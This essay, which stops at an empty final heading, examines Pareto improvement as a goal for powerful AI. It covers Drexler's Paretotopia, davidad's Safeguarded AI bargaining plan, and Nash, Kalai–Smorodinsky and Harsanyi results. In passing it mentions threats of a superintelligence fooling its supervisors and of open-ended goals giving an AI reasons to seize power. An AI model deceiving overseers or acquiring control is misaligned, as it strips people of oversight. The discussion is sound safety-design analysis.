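# Pareto improvement as a minimal positive goal for powerful AI

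## What is a Pareto improvement, and how could it be an AI's goal?

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off. The idea is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and economists have used it to judge policies and markets, especially since the 1930s. Some writers on the future of AI want to use it as a goal for very powerful AI systems. They want these systems to do some good as well as avoid harm, but they doubt that anyone can fully specify human values for a machine to follow. An instruction to benefit some people and harm no one seems to avoid this problem. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler looks to futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off", while David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposes that stakeholders bargain over Pareto-optimal policies.

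A weak Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, while a strict one makes everybody better off. Without a qualifier, the term usually means the weak form. Let $u_i(x)$ be how well off person $i$ is in outcome $x$, and let $b$ be the baseline that $x is compared with. Then $x$ is a Pareto improvement on $b$ if $u_i(x) \geq u_i(b)$ for every person and $u_i(x) > u_i(b)$ for at least one. The baseline might be the world as it is today or as it would develop without the AI's action, and this choice can change whether an outcome counts as a Pareto improvement.

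Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, defines a move from one state of society to another as a Pareto improvement when at least one person prefers the new state and everyone else likes it at least as much as the old one. This test only requires each person to rank the two states, so it doesn't need numbers.

Pareto improvement is easily confused with *Pareto optimality*. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Markey-Towler proves that this is equivalent to no Pareto improvement being available from that outcome. A Pareto improvement may not lead to a Pareto optimal outcome, because further improvements may still be possible.

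Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe each start at a welfare level of 5. An AI could leave things alone or bring about one of three other outcomes.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Verdict against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | |
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Pareto improvement, strict |
| Y | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Pareto improvement, weak |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 4 | 44 | Not a Pareto improvement: Chloe loses |

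X and Y are both Pareto improvements on the baseline. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because moving from X to Y would give Ada four more units but take one each from Ben and Chloe, and moving back would take Ada's four away. Z is not a Pareto improvement on the baseline, because Chloe would lose one unit, even though Ada and Ben would gain thirty between them. But if these four outcomes are the only options, Z is Pareto optimal, since moving from it to any other would make Ada or Ben worse off. So an outcome can be Pareto optimal even though someone limited to Pareto improvements on the baseline could not choose it.

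Preferring Z because of its sum takes two steps that the Pareto test leaves out. The first is aggregation, which combines different people's gains and losses into a single verdict. The second is interpersonal comparison, which here means judging that Ada's gain of fifteen is larger than Chloe's loss of one. That judgment depends on the scale, although the table makes it look like plain arithmetic. Suppose that one unit on Chloe's scale should count for a hundred, so that her column reads 500, 600, 500 and 400. The sums become 510 for the baseline, 612 for X, 515 for Y and 440 for Z, and Z drops from the best outcome to the worst. Chloe ranks the four outcomes in the same order on both scales, so her preferences don't determine which scale is right, and the Pareto verdicts stay the same.

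Economists took up the test because of this independence from scale. The utilitarian tradition in economics, from Jeremy Bentham to Arthur Pigou, had added up people's satisfactions and based policy on the totals. It held that a pound means more to a poor man than to a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises the total. Pareto rejected the addition. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) quotes his *Manual* on the satisfactions of two people: "We can neither add them together nor compare them." He was less strict in practice, and when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society he assumed the problem of comparison was solved. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins made a similar argument against Pigou. Robbins held that claims about who gets more satisfaction from a pound have no scientific foundation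 and are value judgments. Drakopoulos notes that Robbins did not object to using them in policy, as long as whoever used them admitted they were value judgments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, once economists gave up every kind of comparison between people, the Pareto principle was their only remaining basis for judging social welfare. But most public policies hurt somebody, so the principle can't be used to judge them. Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, asked Robbins how he would then defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, British tariffs on imported grain that had propped up landowners' incomes. Harrod wrote in 1938 that if economists applied the ban on comparisons strictly, the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified" (quoted in the HET Website's *The Paretian System*).

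### A filter, an aim or a ranking

When the Pareto criterion doesn't rank two options, an economist relying on it has no advice to give. The effect on an AI could vary, depending on which part of the system applies the criterion.

The goal could work as a filter on actions. Before acting, the system predicts how each person would fare and rejects the action if anyone would be worse off than at the baseline. In the example, the filter allows X and Y and blocks Z. It also allows doing nothing. If the baseline is the world without the AI's intervention, an idle AI produces exactly that baseline and leaves nobody worse off, so inaction always passes, however much good the AI could have done.

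One could tighten the filter so that an action passes only if somebody gains. Inaction would then no longer count as a Pareto improvement, but an AI that did nothing would still comply, because the rule only restricts which changes it may bring about. A filter rules out options without selecting among those that remain, so any action the AI takes has to come from some other goal, such as carrying out its users' requests. That may be a sensible design, but the good the system did would come from the other goal.

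When the rule is used as an aim, the AI seeks Pareto improvements. This aim can be expressed with a formula from Oskar Lange, one of the economists who tried to rebuild welfare economics without comparing people's welfare. In Drakopoulos's summary, Lange treated total welfare as a vector with one entry per person and sought its maximum subject to the condition that nobody's entry goes down. An AI with this aim does not stop at (5, 5, 5) while X and Y are available. It keeps finding and making Pareto improvements until none is left, at which point the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

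But a list of numbers, unlike a single number, usually has many maxima. An AI that moves to X has no Pareto improvement left to make, and neither does one that moves to Y, so the first step settles who gets what. Knut Wicksell, a Swedish contemporary of Pareto's, objected that there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations, and that being one of them does not make an allocation the best for society. Markey-Towler points out that if people care only about their own share, making one person endlessly richer while leaving everybody else where they were is a series of Pareto improvements. From Y the AI could go on to (20, 5, 5) and then to (1000, 5, 5). The same holds when the extra wealth comes from newly discovered goods, which is roughly the position of an AI that keeps inventing things. If every discovery goes to Ada, each state is Pareto optimal until the next discovery. Choosing X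 over Y requires a rule from outside the Pareto test.

The third possible role is a ranking of whole outcomes. The rule compares any two outcomes directly, without a fixed baseline, and places one above the other if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The four outcomes in the table form six pairs, of which the rule ranks two, placing X and Y each above the baseline. It does not rank X against Y, or Z against any other outcome. A more cautious version appears among the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1951 result about whether individual preferences can yield a consistent social ranking. Under this *weak Pareto* condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, A is better than B if everyone prefers A to B. This condition ranks X above the baseline but does not rank Y against it, since Ben and Chloe have no preference between the two.

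It matters whether an AI's designers mean the ranking or the filter, because the ranking leaves Z and the baseline uncompared, while the filter forbids Z. A utilitarian who adds up welfare can accept the ranking, since giving more to someone and less to nobody always raises the sum, and will still choose Z without inconsistency. So although almost everyone agrees that X is better than (5, 5, 5), they need not agree that an AI must leave Z alone. The prohibition needs a separate argument, such as one based on distrust of any machine that imposes losses on people because it calculates a net gain.

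### Why add a positive goal at all

Much of the interest in Pareto improvements among AI researchers starts from a different kind of rule, the boundary constraint. It forbids an AI to intrude on what belongs to a person, such as their body, mind or property, and requires nothing more. Such constraints are attractive because they are modest. *Safety first*, a post on davidad's thinking, argues that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, and that this is hopefully easier to achieve than an AI that fully shares human values.

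davidad's picture of such a system is a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that does "no more and no less" than guarantee its citizens a baseline of security. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (MVP being the software industry's "minimum viable product") collects his descriptions, including a sketch of what the watchman would maximise. Its score is set by whichever citizen fares worst, counting how far others violate that person's boundaries and how far the person falls short of a basic share of natural resources. Violations count as negative and their absence as zero. The watchman is therefore not idle, since it has to stop other people's and other AIs' attacks. But nobody's score can rise above zero. A world in which no one suffers a violation or a shortfall, and in which people die of curable diseases, scores the same as one in which doctors have cured them.

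Davidad would represent a person's boundary as a Markov blanket, a statistical term for the set of variables through which everything inside a system interacts with everything outside it. An AI bound to preserve boundaries could work to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but a tumour grows inside the blanket. In remarks included in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, davidad expected that people would probably not get to use such an AI against cancer.

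This example involves two different failures. One is that the AI may be unable to help because helping would cross the boundary. davidad raises this in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where he imagines an overzealous protector of boundaries that stops a surgeon from cutting into a patient who has agreed to the operation. He proposes a further layer of rules, "boundary protocols", that would let people consent to a crossing, though he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics. Consent will not cover every case, since rescuing an unconscious swimmer means taking hold of someone who cannot agree to it. A critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* objects that it is easy to find situations in which intruding is ethical and holding back would be highly unethical.

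The other failure remains even when consent is no obstacle. Suppose the AI has worked out a cure that the patient would gladly take, and making it would leave nobody worse off. A boundary constraint permits the AI to offer the cure but gives it no reason to. A Pareto requirement, taken as an aim, would require the AI to act, because the patient gains and nobody loses. A broader goal, such as raising total welfare, would also deliver the cure, but it would bring about Z too, which would make Chloe worse off. Markey-Towler, who is critical of the Pareto criterion, calls it the least controversial guide available to anyone who judges actions by their consequences, and a critic in *Equity and the Pareto Principle* concedes that it sounds like "the thing to do, whenever possible". If boundary constraints need a supplement, a Pareto requirement seems to be the smallest one available.

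It is disputable whether they need a positive goal. Under davidad's night watchman proposal, everyone could have their own AI, and the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war. Nothing in the plan stops people or their AIs from curing cancer, so positive goals could be left to them. The case for giving the watchman a positive goal is strongest if it is far more capable than any AI its citizens are allowed to run, or if it stays in charge for decades. Prohibitions alone may not even provide safety. In the same exchange, davidad agreed that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient for safety, and that things like clean water and clean air would probably need to be specified separately. Each of these is a small positive goal that someone has to think of and write down, whereas a Pareto requirement would be one general instruction.

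The instruction does more than fill the gap, because it forbids different actions from the rule against crossing boundaries. If an AI read a person's diary and nobody was ever worse off, it would cross a boundary but pass the Pareto test. Opening a shop that undercuts the one next door crosses no boundary, but it fails the test because the neighbour loses customers. An AI that had to satisfy both rules would do neither.

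## Who has proposed it for the AI transition, and why?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a *common good principle*, under which people should develop superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of ethical ideals that many people share. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes on the book, he saw an advantage in agreeing early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from working together. But few people think a project is important when it is still far off, so a general principle was perhaps as much cooperation as one could expect at that stage.

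The principle falls short of a Pareto requirement because "the benefit of all of humanity" could mean either a gain for each person or a larger total, which would let Ada and Ben prosper at Chloe's expense. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that each person should gain because each is put at risk. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, then whoever builds it endangers everyone, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits in proportion to the risk she bears.

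They also appeal to self-interest. Most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are, and nobody knows who will end up owning the new wealth. Most actors would therefore benefit from agreeing to share some of it, much as people buy insurance. Sharing could also become cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of world output pays everyone $40,000 a year and provides advanced healthcare and much else. They estimate that this would require world output to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, about six doublings. They suggest that a state far richer than that could improve life everywhere with a tiny fraction of its income, so whether it gave anything would matter much more than how much.

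These are reasons to share, but a state or firm with a good chance of taking nearly everything might not hold back. Eric Drexler tries to show that it would.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* in London in 2018 and published an essay with the same title in 2024. In the talk he describes futures that are "strongly approximately preferred by more or less everyone". In the essay he describes reachable futures that a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer, and in which "(almost) no one is worse off" than now. His baseline is therefore the present, and "almost" makes his standard looser than a Pareto requirement.

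He wants to align the goals of people and institutions. He hopes for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. He does not propose building this aim into a machine. He pictures advanced AI as many services that each perform a limited task, with no single system pursuing an overall goal. He develops this picture in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, in which competing AI systems draft plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems carry out the pieces.

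Drexler thinks the main obstacle is that officials cannot yet discuss such futures seriously, because planning for a thousandfold increase in resources sounds like science fiction. He therefore recommends "track two" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks and studies that commit no government. Analysts would draft agreements and contingency plans based on milder assumptions that officials already find plausible, such as widespread automation and very cheap solar power. If events later discredited business as usual, governments would have alternatives ready, and each would know that the others did too.

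### The resource argument in numbers

Drexler uses diagrams of two parties dividing a stock of resources. While the stock is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses. If it grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab most of it. If it grows a thousandfold, he argues, getting a reasonable share matters far more than getting a larger one.

His diagrams carry no probabilities. The calculation that follows adds them, and its assumptions and results are not Drexler's.

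Parties A and B each start with 0.5 units, and new technology multiplies the total by $G$. A can accept an equal split, which gives each party $G/2$, or try to seize 90% of the enlarged total. If the attempt succeeds, A gets $0.9G$ and B gets $0.1G$. If it fails, A stays at 0.5. As in Drexler's work, utility is the logarithm of resources, so doubling a party's holdings adds the same utility whether the party is rich or poor.

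An equal split multiplies A's holdings by $G$, which is a gain of $\ln G$. A successful seizure multiplies them by $1.8G$, a gain of $\ln(1.8G)$, and a failed one gains nothing. If $p$ is the probability of success, A does better on average by attempting the seizure only when

$$p > \frac{\ln G}{\ln(1.8G)}.$$

For a party with linear utility, which values every unit equally, the threshold is $(0.5G-0.5)/(0.9G-0.5)$.

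| Growth of the total | Each party's equal share | After a successful seizure (A / B) | Success chance A needs, logarithmic utility | Success chance A needs, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.75 | 1.35 / 0.15 | 41% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 5 | 9 / 1 | 80% | 53% |
| 1000-fold | 500 | 900 / 100 | 92% | 56% |

With 1.5-fold growth, a party with logarithmic utility should attempt the seizure if it has a 50% chance of success. With 1000-fold growth, even a 90% chance is not enough. For a party with linear utility, the required chance of success never rises above about 56%, however large the growth, so abundance does little to restrain anyone who wants as much as possible.

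Under logarithmic utility, getting 90% instead of 50% is always worth $\ln 1.8$, or about 0.59, whatever the size of the total. But the larger the total, the more A loses if an attempt to seize the larger share fails. With 1.5-fold growth, the equal split is worth 0.41, which is less than the gain from seizing more. With 1000-fold growth, it is worth 6.91, and the extra 0.59 is less than a tenth of that. A party that could seize 90% without any risk would still do so, so Drexler's argument depends on his claim in the talk that "greed brings risk".

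A failed seizure would probably leave A worse off than the calculation assumes. If it left A with a tenth of its starting resources, the threshold would rise to 82% for 1.5-fold growth and 94% for 1000-fold growth. So when growth is modest, A is deterred mainly by the fear of losing a conflict, but when growth is enormous, the value of the peaceful share is enough to deter it. The calculation also assumes that A can count on the equal split. If A thought there was only an even chance that the agreement would hold, and that a breakdown would return both parties to 0.5, the threshold for 1000-fold growth would fall from 92% to 46%, giving A much less reason to hold back.

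Under these assumptions, even a very unequal split can pass the Pareto test. After a successful seizure at 1.5-fold growth, B has 0.15 units, less than a third of what it started with. At 1000-fold growth, B has 100 units, 200 times its starting amount. Once the total has grown more than fivefold, a 90/10 split is a Pareto improvement on the present. Drexler also notes that one party could take a very large share and still leave everyone far better off than now. He expects the parties to aim for a fairer split because the others would resist an attempt to take that much. As with the choice between X and Y, this preference comes from outside the Pareto test, here from what the other parties will tolerate.

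### What the argument requires

The argument requires people to want things whose value diminishes as they get more of them. Drexler points out that people can have enough of some goods, and that sharing information does not use it up. Status is harder to provide for everyone, because only one person can be the richest. Drexler says growth could still end poverty while leaving the ranking unchanged. In his example, which he says is serious, billionaires would build starships while the world's poorest had "only" orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over other people "remains problematic", since extra resources cannot give everyone power over everyone else.

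The parties must also face one large decision and know about it in advance. Drexler says in a footnote that a series of small decisions is not equivalent. A thousandfold expansion equals about seventeen successive 1.5-fold expansions, and parties that looked only one step ahead would face the 41% threshold each time and never the 92% one. Ordinary growth gives even less reason for restraint. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold increase takes about two centuries, and a party that considered only the coming year would need a success chance of about 6%, if it lost nothing by failing. This explains why Drexler stresses preparation so heavily. Abundance that arrives gradually, or that nobody believes in beforehand, does not change what the parties want when they are deciding whether to fight.

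Security is the hardest condition to meet. If B accepted 100 units while A held 900, A could later spend its surplus on weapons. Drexler claims in the essay that defence can be made stable even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere and says the question needs more investigation. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Parties would also need defences that work and ways to verify that nobody was preparing an attack. He hopes AI will make it possible to build such defences quickly and on a large scale.

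Drexler also argues there that no actor can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because progress is hard to predict, rivals may have secret capabilities, and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. If he is right, few parties with logarithmic utility could honestly claim the 92% chance of winning they would need. A party with linear utility would need only slightly better than even odds, and could more easily convince itself that it had them.

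Drexler makes further concessions in his footnotes, and one helps his case. Strictly applied, logarithmic utility gives the same value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but Drexler thinks most people would care much more about the first. If so, logarithmic utility overstates the value of a seizure to people choosing from today's position, and the true threshold for 1000-fold growth is above 92%.

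Drexler makes other concessions that limit his claim. His model of resources covers only one cause of conflict, and he expects religion, ethnicity and grievance to outlast the scarcity that he believes helped produce them. He also says he has not dealt with the "deep disruptions of human affairs" that great technological power would bring. He considers it moot whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present. For example, a carpenter might consume a hundred times as much as before and still think life worse because nobody needs carpenters. Drexler's argument gives parties a reason not to fight over resources, but it does not show that each person would be better off overall, which a Pareto improvement requires.

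### davidad's thirteenth problem

davidad's proposal is more procedural. In 2023 he published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which sets out thirteen problems and his intended solution to each. Most of them concern ways of losing control, such as goals that fail in unfamiliar situations or a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors. The thirteenth is an obligation on the people who make the plans. They should propose ways through the AI transition that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens".

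davidad applies two standards of improvement. A plan should be better for citizens by their own lights, and also "from a depersonalized well-being perspective", which suggests an assessment of how well a life is going that does not depend on whose life it is. The two can disagree. If a doctor gives a blood transfusion to a patient who refuses it on religious grounds, the patient may be better off by the impersonal standard and worse off by their own. A plan that had to satisfy both standards could not include that transfusion.

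His reasons are partly moral, though he marks the reference to moral philosophy with a question mark. His practical reason is that engineers, governments and other stakeholders must be able to feel good about the work and cooperate "without hiding their goals". Like Drexler, he wants mutual benefit to make cooperation possible, but he also names a method for choosing among the beneficial plans, which Drexler does not.

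Under this method, stakeholders submit their own models of the world and their own specifications of what a plan should achieve. The planners then search for the Nash bargaining solution, the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement point. davidad's disagreement point is a random dictator, meaning that one person drawn by lot decides. A critic in the comments objected that a fanatic might win the draw. Someone who appears to be davidad replied with a narrower version, in which the winner would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence.

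The world without superintelligence sets the minimum welfare for each citizen, and the lottery sets the starting point for bargaining over everything above that minimum. Suppose an AI could create fifteen new units of welfare for Ada, Ben and Chloe, who each have five. A selfish lottery winner would take all fifteen and leave the other two with five each. If all three dislike risk, each would prefer a certain gain of five units to a one-in-three chance of gaining fifteen, so an equal split is better for everyone than the lottery.

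### How it fits with bounded tasks and boundaries

Read with the rest of davidad's list, this thirteenth item is not an instruction to benefit humanity without limit. He would specify the absence of catastrophe, and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks" such as supplying clean water, instead of human values. This would leave time to work on the harder problem of what people ultimately want.

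A Pareto requirement used as an aim would be open-ended, and almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to acquire power and keep running. davidad wants tasks to be limited so that these reasons are weak. The AI's score would stop rising once a plan reached a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. Otherwise, the AI could always gain a little more certainty by taking more control. Plans would lose points for moving the world away from what would have happened if no powerful AI had acted. The system would also run on a timer, and nothing that happened after it ran out would count towards the score.

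Such limits deliberately give up some Pareto improvements. Suppose two otherwise identical plans have a 98% and a 99.9% chance of delivering clean water. Everyone would prefer the second, but an AI whose score is capped at 98% would have no reason to choose it. Davidad's phrase "as close as possible" allows for this. He accepts a less beneficial plan in return for a system that is easier to check and has less to gain from seizing control.

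Whatever its purpose, a plan may leave its box only if someone can verify that it meets safety criteria, including respect for people's natural boundaries. Davidad adds that this can work even if AI systems never value humans as ends in themselves. The good comes from the task that the stakeholders agreed on, and the boundary constraints keep the AI from doing harm while it performs the task. In the comments, Davidad gave the whole approach only about a 30% chance of working in time.

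### What became of the idea

Davidad pursued the approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, which backed his Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the work of other AI systems against a mathematical model and a safety specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals published that October, offered £3.4 million for research on how society should govern such systems. One of the problems it listed was how to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" when stakeholders have irreconcilable goals and different tolerances for risk. The systems were meant to serve a "multi-stakeholder notion of public good".

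This is recognisably the bargaining from the thirteenth item, but the call did not specify a bargaining solution. It suggested that researchers explore the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and find a policy there. An outcome on the frontier can still leave someone worse off, as outcome Z leaves Chloe. Protection for people like her would have to come from the disagreement point or from other measures that the call invited, such as insurance for workers whose occupations AI disrupts and ways to redistribute benefits. The agency later funded six teams.

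In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. The programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI and put more effort into tools for mathematical verification. His leading example of an application was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. He later became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

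In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The thesis does not mention Pareto improvements, but it still includes the bargaining research, as a way to combine stakeholders' preferences about acceptable risks, including when information about those preferences is incomplete. It also keeps a narrower kind of baseline. A specification might limit how much the system increases the probability of some harm, compared with doing nothing, but this would not establish whether each citizen is better off.

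The change weakens the practical case for the thirteenth item on davidad's list. He had assumed that countries would negotiate the objectives of a transition plan, and bargaining over Pareto improvements was a way to do so. Without such negotiations, the mathematics can still help a hospital network or an electricity operator settle a dispute about risk, but few of the world's citizens would be involved.

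### The role each proposal gives the rule

Bostrom's common good principle sets an aim for the people who build superintelligence, but it includes no test of whether anyone is left worse off. Bostrom and colleagues later also use a Pareto ranking. They call an outcome inefficient if it is not Pareto optimal, and count the waste from AI races and failed cooperation as inefficiency. They argue for giving everyone a share on grounds of fairness and insurance.

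Drexler also uses a ranking, but he does not require unanimity. States, firms and individuals compare whole futures with the present, and the futures that nearly all of them rank far above it become shared targets for policy. Institutions use the ranking to choose policies, and their AI systems carry out the limited tasks that follow from those policies.

davidad's version comes closest to a filter. A plan should leave no citizen worse off than they would be without superintelligence, and bargaining selects among the plans that pass. People apply the filter before an AI carries out the plan, and the AI itself receives only a bounded task and the safety constraints. So neither Drexler nor davidad would instruct a machine to go out and look for Pareto improvements. Drexler does not think that advanced AI needs an overall goal, and davidad regards an open-ended one as dangerous.

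## Does the rule avoid weighing one person's gains against another's?

The rule avoids weighing one person's gains against another's when an AI applies it to a single proposed change. The AI compares each person's life after the change with their own life at the baseline, never with anyone else's. davidad's filter on plans for the AI transition requires only comparisons of this kind.

The difficulty starts when several changes pass the test, as X and Y did, and the AI can make only one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes this problem for AI systems that must balance conflicting values such as free expression and safety. A system can keep a Pareto frontier of options without ranking them, but it must pick one when it acts. It can apply weights that nobody has made explicit, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which becomes impractical when there are many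 decisions. An AI that chooses among different people's gains faces the same choice.

### Four ways to divide a hundred

Suppose an AI's discovery is worth 100 units of money to two people, A and B, who get nothing unless they agree how to split it. A receives $x$ and B receives $y = 100 - x$. A's utility is $x$ and B's is $\sqrt{y}$, and each prefers the option with the higher average utility. A would give up a 50% chance of the whole 100 only for a guaranteed 50 or more. B is more cautious and would give it up for a guaranteed 25, because $\sqrt{25} = 5$ is half of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

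Every split is Pareto optimal and a Pareto improvement on no deal, even the one in which A takes everything, so the Pareto test can't narrow the choice. Four well-known rules can narrow it, and they lead to very different splits.

Nash bargaining, the rule davidad chose, maximises the product of the two gains, $x\sqrt{100-x}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(100-x) = x$, so A receives about 66.7.

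The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible utility. That maximum is 100 for A and 10 for B, so the rule requires $x/100 = \sqrt{y}/10$, and A receives about 61.8.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum $x + \sqrt{y}$. Extra money always raises A's utility by 1 per unit, and it raises B's faster than that only while B has less than a quarter of a unit. B therefore receives 0.25 and A receives 99.75.

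Equal gains requires $x = \sqrt{y}$. B needs about 90.5 units of money to reach a utility of 9.5, which leaves A with 9.5.

Multiplying B's utility by ten or by a hundred would not change which gambles B accepts, so we cannot tell from B's choices which scale is correct. The table gives A's share on each scale.

| Rule | B's utility is √y | B's utility is 10√y | B's utility is 100√y |
|---|---|---|---|
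| Nash bargaining | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Utilitarian sum | 99.75 | 75 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 9.5 | 61.8 | 99.0 |

Rescaling one person's utility multiplies every Nash product by the same number, so the largest product stays the largest. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction, that number cancels out. Rescaling can change the result under the other two rules. If B's utility is scaled up, adding utilities favours giving B the money, while equalising them means B needs less of it to match A. An AI that uses either rule must first decide how many units of A's utility one unit of B's is worth, which is an interpersonal comparison.

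### What the scale-free rules use instead

The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only his rule meets four conditions on bargaining between two parties. The result must be Pareto optimal. If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility must not change the result. Removing options that the parties did not choose must not change it either.

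Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three conditions in 1975 and replaced the fourth with one about adding options. If new options leave A's best possible result unchanged and let B do at least as well as before at every level of A's utility, B must not end up worse off. Both rules choose the same outcome when either person's utility is rescaled, because the third condition requires it.

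Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky respond differently to a cap on A's share. If a law stops A from receiving more than 80, Nash bargaining still gives A 66.7, because that split remains available. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A's best possible result falls from 100 to 80, and A's share falls from 61.8 to about 54.2. If the government later repeals the law, A's share returns to 61.8 and B loses about 7.6 units, although the repeal only added options.

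Nash bargaining can also leave someone worse off when the available options improve. Suppose the best available pairs of utilities lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (1, 0), and the parties get (0, 0) without a deal. Nash bargaining selects the pair with the largest product, (0.75, 0.75). A discovery then improves the frontier, so that it runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and drops straight down from there. The second party could now do at least as well as before at every level of the first party's utility. But the largest product is now at (1, 0.7), so the second party's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

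An AI that keeps inventing things could leave someone worse off than the day before if it recalculates the bargain after each discovery. Kalai showed in 1977 that, if the parties can always discard some of their gains, only a rule of equal gains treats them symmetrically, never settles for less when both could gain more, and never makes anyone lose when options expand. Equalizing gains requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

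The scale-free rules avoid that comparison by relying on attitudes to risk. Nash bargaining gives B only a third of the money because B is more cautious than A. If B were as willing to gamble as A, they would split it equally. People who would be badly hurt by a loss are often cautious for that reason, so the rule can give less to people who need more. The result also depends on what each party gets without a deal, which is zero for both in this example.

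An AI that maximised $x + w\sqrt{y}$, where $w$ is the weight on B's utility, would give B $w^2/4$ units of money. It would reproduce the Nash split with a weight of about 11.5, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split with about 12.4 and equal gains with about 19. This supports Spizzirri's point about implicit weights, but the weights don't show that anyone made a moral judgment. If the amount to divide quadruples to 400 units, the weight that reproduces the Nash split doubles to about 23. That change is a by-product of the calculation and doesn't reflect any view of how much B matters.

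### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an AI can't let the weights shift in this way if it meets certain conditions. The first is that each person ranks lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, by their expected utility. The second is that the social ranking, which here is the AI's, does so too and is complete, so that for any two lotteries it either puts one above the other or counts them as equally good. *Measure of Morality* (2025) treats this as an assumption separate from the corresponding one about individuals. The third condition is unanimity. In the form used by Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the social ranking must agree. It follows that the social ranking has the form

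$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $c$ is a constant, no weight $w_i$ is negative and at least one is positive.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must rank them equally. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them, and the social value is the average of the two social values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list plus a constant. Because the social ranking respects unanimous preferences, none of the weights needs to be negative.

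An AI that meets the three conditions therefore trades one person's utility against another's at a fixed rate, whether or not its designers wrote one down. The theorem doesn't determine the rate. Multiplying B's utility by ten and dividing B's weight by ten gives the same ranking, so a weight of one has no meaning until someone chooses the scale. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent only choices between gambles, so a weighted sum of them may not be a sum of welfare, but even if he is right, the weights determine who gets what.

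Harsanyi also wanted to leave out antisocial preferences. His theorem is further limited because it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen.

The theorem doesn't apply to the bargaining rules because they violate its second condition. The Nash product is 100 × 0 = 0 if A gets everything and 0 × 10 = 0 if B does. A coin toss between the two gives A an expected utility of 50 and B one of 5, for a product of 250. An AI that ranked options by this product would prefer the toss to either of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser does.

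There is an argument for this, although it may look like an error. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for something indivisible can be fairer than giving it to one person outright. But an AI that follows this reasoning has to remember that it has already tossed the coin. Once A has won, the product is back at zero, so an AI that looked only at the options ahead would toss again.

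### Leaving the ranking incomplete

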